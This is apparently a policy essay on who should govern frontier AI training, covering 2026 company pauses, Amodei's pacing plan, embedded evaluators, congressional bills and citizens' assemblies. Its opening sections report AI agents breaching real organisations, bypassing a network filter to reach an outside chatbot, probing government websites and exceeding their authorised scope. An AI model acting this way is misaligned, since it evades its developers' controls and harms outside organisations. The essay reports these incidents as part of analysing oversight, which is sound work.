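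By summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some of their work. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

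OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. According to Axios, it also announced plans to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The pause lasted at most eleven days, ending on 1 October. AP, also drawing on OpenAI's statements, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which the company's agents had probed US government websites.

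OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). The decision was about release and did not require OpenAI to stop training other models.

These pauses are good evidence that officers will sometimes accept delay and lost revenue without being ordered to. But each pause in training came after models had already got out of bounds, and nobody outside either company could have reversed any of these decisions. The lack of an outside check matters more for the decisions that allowed more risk, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge and OpenAI's restart, than for the pauses, which an outsider would rarely want to overturn.

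Outsiders also had little power to demand reasons. California's incident reports need not explain a decision to stop or restart training, and a company that changes its safety framework must publish its reasons but does not need the state's consent. Bonta's lawsuit goes further, because a court can order OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify. That evidence would come months after the decisions and cover only matters relevant to the alleged breaches of law.

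### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which many agents had worked together against targets nobody had given them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

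Amodei's plan would pace AI development without halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two would be useful now because researchers can study deception and cheating in real systems.

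Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei warned that the second step would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in parallel with legislation.

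OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's proposal would not affect the decision whether to scale.

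Amodei's essay links its central phrase to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. Employees may be the most effective existing check on officers. They understand the systems, companies compete to hire them, and they can leave. But employers don't have to reply to a letter, and many employees own shares that gain value when the company grows. An employee who sees a danger may also be unable to describe it publicly without revealing company secrets.

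In November, Amodei went beyond voluntary action and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The officer who has argued most publicly for slowing down therefore also wants legal limits on what officers may do. He still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and the benefits are large. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, though after February outsiders have some reason to ask what would hold the company to that.

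### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can study that information in confidence and then publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted text. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

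OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. ITPro, Mother Jones and Reuters describe the terms at the two companies. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
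| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can withhold some information and chooses which staff Apollo may interview |
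| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, to find and fix faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Altman had promised employee-like access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. The terms do include one useful protection for outsiders. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least tell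 when Apollo has found no problem because it could not look.

The arrangement somewhat supports the race-to-the-top argument. Within about two months of Anthropic's pledge, its main rival had also involved outsiders, though on weaker terms.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails because the evaluators do not report to a public body with the power to act. In the United States, resident bank examiners work for a public agency such as the Federal Reserve, which can order a bank to change its conduct. METR decides its own findings and publishes them, but it cannot stop a run and reports to no agency that must respond. The companies also choose their evaluators. If a legislature required evaluators to report to a public body that could act on their findings, they could become much more powerful without any change in their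 daily work.

### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six company heads signed on 29 September covers training as well as deployment. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to make its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

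The administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and set deadlines, Reuters reported. By 31 December, the companies are to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, their target date for the board committee's review, they are to have minimum internal standards in place.

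Supporters of company control see the accord as evidence that voluntary action can work quickly. Six competitors accepted the same structure in one day, while Congress had spent months without agreeing on a law. The dates also give the press and lawmakers something definite to check. But the reports go no further than the board, whose directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and the published terms include no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches 'Super Intelligence' Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The text leaves open turning the commitments into law.

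### "Who elected you?"

In the CBS interview, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei answered, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. OpenAI has taken a similar public position. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in June that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", according to Fortune (2026). The Townhall columnist was more willing than the officers to defend their role, and replied that nobody had elected them and nobody should have.

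Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, thinks Amodei's discomfort does not address the main issue. He argues that if AI will change society as much as Amodei predicts, a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it. Companies instead ask the public how to adjust something they have already decided to make. Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, had about 1,000 Americans help revise the principles that guide Anthropic's Claude models, but the company remained free to ignore the result. Lovely calls this dressed-up market research. He doubts that any public would choose to let AI improve itself if a referendum or a citizens' assembly chosen by lottery could decide.

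Amodei had replied to a related criticism by insisting that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He told CBS in September that some form of joint oversight by elected governments might be the right direction, because a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. He said setting it up would be "the work of years". Lovely compares that timetable with Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both are right, the company will make the most important decisions before the governments have any means of taking part.

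Amodei's best answer to this is pacing, which he argues would leave more time for public deliberation. People who had no say in the last run could still have one in the next. Lovely's prediction about how the public would vote may also be wrong, especially if the question included the medical benefits that Amodei expects. But more time gives the public a say only if someone consults it and the companies have to accept the answer. When CBS asked whether he would hand over Anthropic to the right combination of governments, Amodei said he did not know about "handing over" and spoke of oversight instead.

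## The case for decision by elected legislatures

Voters choose legislators and can remove them, which gives legislators a claim to authority that Amodei admits he lacks. People have long disputed how much that claim should count in highly technical matters, most fully over nuclear weapons.

### Dahl's argument against guardians

In the 1980s a small circle of American officials and strategists decided how many nuclear warheads the country should own and where to aim them. Many people thought this sensible because the subject seemed too complicated for anyone else. Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, disagreed in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued first that true guardians would need to know what the public good is and how to achieve it, and would need "virtue", in the old sense of the ability and will to pursue it.

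Dahl argued that technical training supplies only part of what such decisions require. A weapons scientist can calculate the damage a warhead would do, but is no better qualified than anyone else to say how many foreign civilians a country may threaten to kill in order to deter an attack. The argument applies closely to AI. An engineer may be able to estimate the chance that a new model will escape its developer's control, but this skill does not help to decide whether a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe is worth accepting to get medicines five years sooner.

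Dahl's other argument was that citizens may be unable to take power back from guardians who turn out to be foolish or selfish. He accepted that citizens may hand decisions to experts, provided they keep final control and can reverse the arrangement, but under guardianship they give up that control. Nuclear weapons offer some evidence for his argument. Van Buuren points out in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Since 2016, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a president uses nuclear weapons first, but Congress has never passed their bill.

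The same history counts against trusting legislatures with AI, because Congress sat throughout the period and did not take control of atomic energy policy. Dahl himself wrote in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear policy, 2016). Secrecy was part of the reason, and AI policy could end up outside democratic control in the same way if governments come to treat the most capable models as weapons.

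Some critics reject Dahl's premise about moral knowledge. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko argues that governing takes virtues and competences that some people inevitably have more of than others, and therefore questions the moral case for universal suffrage. Such differences are plausible between individuals, since some people do think more carefully about right and wrong, but much less plausible between professions. Nobody has shown that machine learning researchers are wiser than nurses about how much danger to impose on strangers. A society that wanted to give power to the wise would also first need a way to identify them.

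Dahl's argument gives elected politicians a strong claim to set a limit on risk, as the British government sets the inflation target, but only a weak claim to examine a particular model's test results.

### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, says that experts would not be entitled to rule even if they knew best about both values and facts. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people judge them better. But he asks anyone who infers authority from this, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy".

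Estlund's objection rests on what it takes to justify forcing people to obey. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he considers a proposal to give economists extra votes because they understand economic policy better. He argues that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists are the right people to trust, so the economists' power cannot be justified to them, even if their doubts are mistaken. Estlund thinks a democratic procedure can do better because it does not require anyone to accept that a particular group is wiser than the rest.

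Caplan replied that a majority also forces people to obey. He argued that voters who impose a tariff boss consumers around, and that a panel of economists that struck the tariff down would be protecting those consumers. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority bosses people, and accepted that some bosses can be legitimate. He denied only that knowing best is enough to make someone a legitimate boss. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

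Caplan's reply is most persuasive when a mistake would be fatal. If a majority were about to approve a training run that a few researchers knew would end in disaster, most people would want them to stop it and would worry later about whether the researchers had the authority. But the public would have to know which researchers were right. Experts on AI disagree, so a policy of obeying the experts does not settle what to do. According to Common Dreams, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, whereas Amodei calls a pause undesirable. *Authority and Expertise* concludes more generally that citizens of a divided society normally have no reason to follow experts, or have reason to follow different ones, so no single expert has authority over them all.

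Legislators also have to choose between experts, but voters can hold them accountable for that choice. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the Senate in December that he was not an expert but listened to experts, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who puts the chance that AI will lead to human extinction at 10 to 20%. If Sanders has picked the wrong expert, his constituents can vote against him.

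Estlund's argument does not rule out expert agencies, because an agency that Congress creates gets its authority from a statute rather than from knowing best. The argument is stronger against company officers, who have no such statutory authority.

### A ban, and who would apply it

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a plan for the most direct form of legislative control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent systems, and a pause on other "advanced AI" work until a new cabinet-level agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would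 face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's sponsors justify it partly by citing the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe. A statute would turn these commitments into legal duties, which the companies could not drop the way Anthropic dropped its pledge in February.

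Today, training goes ahead if nobody makes a decision. The bill's pause would make it wait, which would give companies a reason to help the agency write its rules quickly.

The ban's scope depends heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The bill might therefore outlaw products that people already use if it is read strictly, while a looser reading would leave the agency to judge when a system has gone too far.

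The pause, though sweeping, would also end in delegation to a cabinet department whose head the president appoints. Once the agency had its rules in place, training could resume on terms that officials had written, without another vote in Congress.

Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill in March 2026 to halt data centre construction, which keeps more power in Congress. WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* quotes a clause that would stop all new projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation and expressly lifts the restriction. Congress itself would have to decide to let construction restart. But if it could not agree, the freeze would last indefinitely, whether or not the danger remained.

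### Letting only Congress change the scope

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, takes a more gradual approach. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs secret nuclear research and some of the world's most powerful computers. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. The bill would also cover developers who had only taken steps to start such a training run.

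A developer could not release a model without taking part, but the bill does not require the model to pass. The department would give the company a report on the risks it found, and the company could then release the model anyway. The department also could not stop a training run. The scheme is therefore a weak kind of licence, which a company keeps by cooperating. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, this would hurt even the largest companies. But the largest developers spend billions of dollars a year on AI, and some might think a year's lead was worth the fine.

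Congress would make the large decisions, using evidence gathered by officials. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, which would change the law's reach, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution has the force of law once both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, the department would send Congress a yearly plan for permanent oversight, covering licensing and nationalisation.

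The drawback is slow adjustment, which is also a weakness of the FRONTIER bill's thresholds. The Secretary might notice within weeks that the definition had become too narrow, but a minority in the Senate could delay a new one. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill also provides no new money, so the department would have to pay for testing from existing funds.

### Why one chamber cannot veto

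Congress might prefer to let an agency decide each case and keep the right to object. It did this for half a century through the legislative veto, a provision in nearly 200 statutes that let one chamber, or sometimes both, cancel an official's decision without the president's approval.

The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation because of the hardship it would cause. The statute let either chamber of Congress overrule such a decision, and in 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote. The Court held, seven to two, that this violated the Constitution. Congressional action that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is an exercise of legislative power, so both chambers must pass it and the president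 must have a chance to veto it. Under this ruling, a law allowing the Commerce Department to license a training run "unless the House objects within 30 days" would be invalid.

Justice Byron White's dissent in *Chadha* raised a worry much like Dahl's about guardians. Without the legislative veto, he argued, Congress must either refuse to delegate and try to write rules for matters it cannot foresee, or delegate and lose control of how officials use the power. *Chadha* also makes delegated power harder to take back. Presidents rarely refuse to sign a law giving an agency power, but if a later president likes how the agency uses it, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to take it away.

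The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is a partial substitute. Agencies must send new rules to Congress, which has about 60 working days to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The act limits Senate debate, which prevents a filibuster, so a simple majority can pass the resolution. If the resolution becomes law, the rule is void and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form without new legislation.

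The act is poorly suited to AI. The president can veto the resolution, and normally would, since the agency is part of the administration. Congress has used the act almost entirely just after a change of president, to cancel the previous administration's late rules. The act also covers only rules of general application, so Congress could use it to cancel a regulation that set a safety threshold but not a licence for one company's training run. If Congress cancelled a threshold because it was too lax, the agency could be left unsure how to replace it, given the ban on similar rules.

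Congress can lawfully keep stronger control over an official's decision. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, pointed out after *Chadha* that a statute can provide that the decision has no effect until Congress confirms it by law. Either chamber can then block the decision by declining to pass the confirmation, which gives each nearly the power that the Court took away. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill uses this method for its definition.

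| Arrangement | If Congress does nothing | Can one chamber stop the run or rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No statute on training (today) | The run goes ahead | No |
| Legislative veto by one chamber | The run goes ahead | It could until 1983; now unconstitutional |
| Congressional Review Act | The agency's rule stands | No |
| Approval by joint resolution | The run or rule waits | Yes, by not voting for it |

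Finland has required parliament to approve individual technical projects. Before anyone may build a nuclear power plant there, the government must decide that the plant serves the overall good of society, and parliament must then accept or reject that decision without amending it. The nuclear safety authority assesses the plan separately, and the host municipality must agree. Parliament rejected a fifth reactor in 1993 and approved one by 107 votes to 92 in 2002.

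The Finnish procedure for approving reactors could work for training runs. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a parliament could vote on the largest runs each year and leave the rest to officials. But a reactor's design hardly changes over years of planning, whereas a model changes during training. A parliament that approved a run would need to set conditions under which the approval lapsed and have someone check them every day.

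### Money and hearings

Refusing money is the easiest legislative power to use, because a programme that needs public funds stops when the legislature does nothing. Congress ended the Clinch River breeder reactor, an experimental nuclear plant in Tennessee, this way in 1983. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress cannot stop them this way, but it can fund oversight. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests using a spending or defence bill to fund CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Presidents find such bills hard to veto because a veto could shut down the government or leave the armed forces without a budget.

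Hearings supply much of what was missing when OpenAI restarted training in October. A committee can call executives, question them under oath and publish a judgement, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense. Wiblin's proposed questions include which models the companies are training now, with how much computing power, and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. Punishment is less certain, because if an executive defies a subpoena, the chamber can refer the case to the Justice Department, which may decline to prosecute. But lying to Congress is a crime, and bad publicity would hurt a company that is about to sell shares.

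### What the November elections changed

At the time of the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate, where they had 53 seats to the Democrats' 47 (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026). From January, Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. In the House, Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, counts 260 seats for Democrats. Republicans have at least 173, and two Louisiana races are still to come.

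Gioino (2026) explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that a majority controls which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. The Sanders and Casar bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to bring it back in January. He is in line to chair the health, education and labour committee, which would let him hold hearings on AI but not bring his bill out of Commerce.

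Passing a law will be much harder than holding a hearing. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, or keep talking to prevent a vote, unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end the debate. If the president vetoes a bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | House votes needed | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed |
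|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill | 218 | 51 | None |
| End a filibuster | Does not apply | 60 | 4 senators |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 | 30 representatives and 11 senators |

Four Republican senators seem open to AI legislation. Hawley has written his own bill, and Wiblin names John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans pushing for action. In September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that John Thune and Ted Cruz were working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But these senators do not support the same bill, and Cruz wants federal rules to replace state rules, a change many Democrats oppose.

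A veto override looks out of reach for now. A quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of Republican representatives would have to defy a president of their own party, who has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. Each Democratic defection would require one more Republican vote. Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack would change Trump's mind or produce the votes.

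Some narrower measures could pass. Wiblin expects wide support for making companies protect their model weights from Chinese theft before they train anything more powerful. That would be a condition on scaling, though its purpose would be to stop spies rather than to make the model safe. The Senate can also reject the president's nominees for AI-related posts without Republican votes, and he cannot veto a rejection.

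The election gives the new majority only a loose mandate to act on AI. People also voted on the cost of living, the war with Iran and corruption, and the result doesn't show the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a plan for the first 100 days that concentrates on living costs and investigations of the administration. AI legislation will have to compete with these priorities for time.

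### Lobbying and technical staff

Sanders speaks of "hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying efforts" by large technology companies, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He is campaigning against those companies and gave no breakdown, but their heavy spending is not in doubt. Money has the most influence on decisions that few voters follow, such as how to define an "advanced" system. If Congress had to approve each new definition, lobbyists could try to delay the vote every time.

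Large majorities make it harder for the industry to block bills. Michele Swers, a professor of government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can have great influence when its majority is narrow. House Democrats will be able to lose 42 of their own votes and still pass a bill, so a handful of members close to the industry could not block one alone. Lobbyists could still defeat the bill in the Senate.

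Congress also has few people who could check what a company tells it. Its Office of Technology Assessment, a small expert staff that served both parties, gave legislators their own source of advice until it closed in 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. In 1984, while President Reagan was promoting a shield against Soviet missiles, the office published a study by the physicist Ashton Carter, which concluded that a near-perfect defence was too remote a prospect to guide policy. The Government Accountability Office does some of this work now. But a committee that asked OpenAI whether a new design had made a model's reasoning harder to monitor would need specialists of its own to judge the answer.

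AP reports that lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1946–1977) is both a model and a warning. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee's members became experts. But they also became champions of the industry they oversaw, and their chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed hard for the hydrogen bomb. Rotating members and giving outside critics a formal right to testify would reduce that danger, though rotation would leave members with less experience.

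### People who cannot vote

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if a training run in California went catastrophically wrong, most of the people it harmed would have had no vote for Congress. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* similarly argues that a single state cannot control nuclear weapons democratically, because many of the people they would affect live outside its borders.

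This weakens the case for legislatures, though it does not strengthen the case for company officers or a national agency, who represent foreigners no better. It is a stronger objection to Congress allowing a dangerous run, which exposes foreigners to a risk they never accepted, than to Congress forbidding one, which usually denies them only a benefit they were not yet receiving. A national legislature therefore has a better claim to forbid a run on the world's behalf than to allow one. However, a ban would also endanger foreigners if it let a less careful country build the same system first.

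The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. If the president submitted such an agreement as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators present would have to consent. With every senator voting, that would be 67, the same number needed to override a veto.

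## The case for decision by citizens themselves

A national legislature represents only a small share of the people whom a failed training run could harm. Some political theorists want to ask those people directly whether scaling should proceed, through either a popular vote or a citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a group drawn by lottery to mirror a population, which hears evidence, debates and reaches a conclusion. On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's first call to slow down, the Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, proposed such an assembly for the whole world in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026).

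### Why rivals who want to slow down keep racing

Landemore and Tang ask why none of the heads of the leading labs can simply slow down, though they agree that development is moving too fast. They answer that the labs are racing each other inside a larger race between Washington and Beijing. American labs and officials cite the larger race ("if we slow down, China wins") as their main reason to resist binding rules at home, so ending it would remove the excuse for the race between the labs.

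Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, than to the prisoner's dilemma many people take them for. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so only an authority above both could stop them. In a stag hunt, a party of hunters can bring down a stag, which would feed them for days, only if everyone keeps to their post. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but they all prefer the stag and would leave only after losing faith in the others. The stag stands for a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one lab or country gains by racing alone.

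Whether trust is enough for two countries to slow down depends on how they value each outcome. Suppose, with invented values, that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing ahead alone 3, racing against a rival who also races 1, and slowing down alone 0. A country that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p expects 4p from slowing down and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better whenever p is above one half. If racing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the country expects 4p + 1 from racing, which is more than 4p however much it trusts its rival.

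Trust is also harder to build among many players. With the first set of values and five companies, each company slows down only if it sees more than a 50% chance that all four others will too. If it is 80% sure of each rival, and their choices are independent, that chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so it races. If it is 90% sure of each, the chance is 66%, so it slows down.

The stag hunt describes the labs better than it describes the governments. Altman and Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's call, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. But Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's wish to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.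 A government that wanted a shared slowdown but distrusted its rival might say the same things in public, so these remarks do not refute the stag hunt model. But a government that really believes the danger is exaggerated sees little value in a shared slowdown, and reassurance about its rival will not change its choice.

### Verification and a credible witness

Landemore and Tang argue that the frontier can be slowed through assurance, without a single world power to coerce everyone. Each party needs to see that the others are doing their part, which takes verification and a witness all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to admit could do some of the verification, but they cannot be the witness, because the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they judge against. A rival lab would have reason to doubt their verdict, and a rival government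 would have more.

The proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments. The obvious way to make it representative is a lottery weighted by population. In an assembly of 100, this would give about 18 seats to Indians, 17 to Chinese citizens and 4 to Americans, so people from the two racing countries would hold about a fifth of the seats.

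Independence from governments would be harder to secure. Organisers would need official permission to recruit freely in China, and Chinese members who had to go home afterwards might not feel able to vote against Beijing's position. Chinese officials might be equally suspicious of members briefed by Western academics.

An assembly's verdict can provide assurance only if it is believed. A lay assembly cannot inspect a data centre, so its judgement of whether a lab is keeping to the set pace can be no better than the reports it receives. It would add more by setting the thresholds and appointing the inspectors, both of which the labs now control. Assurance does not always need citizens, either. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases without relying on a neutral public to vouch for the results. The stag hunt is therefore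 a better argument for neutral inspectors than for an assembly, and the case for citizens has to rest mainly on who is entitled to set the pace.

### Why everyone at risk might deserve a say

A people cannot vote on who belongs to it, because someone would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. The all-affected principle addresses this old problem in democratic theory by giving a say to everyone whom a decision affects. Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), thought it probably the best general principle of inclusion. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argued in a 2007 article that its implications are much broader than most democrats expect. Since almost any decision could affect almost anyone, depending on which option wins, he concluded that in principle nearly everyone everywhere should have a vote on nearly everything.

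Giving everyone affected by a decision a vote on it sounds absurd in most cases. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick explained why being affected cannot be enough. If four men propose to a woman, her answer deeply affects all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a narrower test. They see a stronger moral case for sharing a decision when it harms or benefits third parties, when those people cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify consulting them. A training run that might cause a global catastrophe clearly passes this test. Nozick's suitors could not opt out of being refused either, but a refusal takes nothing that belonged to them, whereas a catastrophe would take people's lives.

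Others, including the political theorist David Miller, would give the vote only to people whom a government coerces through its laws. On this view, Congress must consider the lives of foreigners when it decides about a training run but need not give them a vote. The distinction works for tariffs, because a foreign exporter can sell elsewhere and appeal to their own government. It is much less convincing for a risk of death from which no other government can protect its people. It also gives members of Congress no reason beyond conscience to take foreign lives seriously.

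Everyone can have a say without voting on every decision. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* notes that AI affects everybody but that not everybody can take part in every decision, so it recommends choosing people by lot and rotating them. People are then equal in having the same chance of selection. Larger groups reflect public opinion more reliably. If 55% of humanity opposed a training run, a perfectly random assembly of 100 would still contain fewer than 50 opponents about 13% of the time. With 1,000 members, the chance falls below 1 in 1,000.

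### Referendums, public comment and company consultations

A referendum gives every voter a direct say. The US Constitution does not provide for a national one, but about half the states let citizens put a law on the ballot by petition, including California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. California's legislature cannot repeal such a law without voters' approval, unless the law itself allows it. A limit on training passed this way would have some of the durability that Majone wanted from independent agencies. But a company could move its training to another state, and nobody outside California could vote. A yes-or-no question also suits a general limit better than the details of a particular training run.

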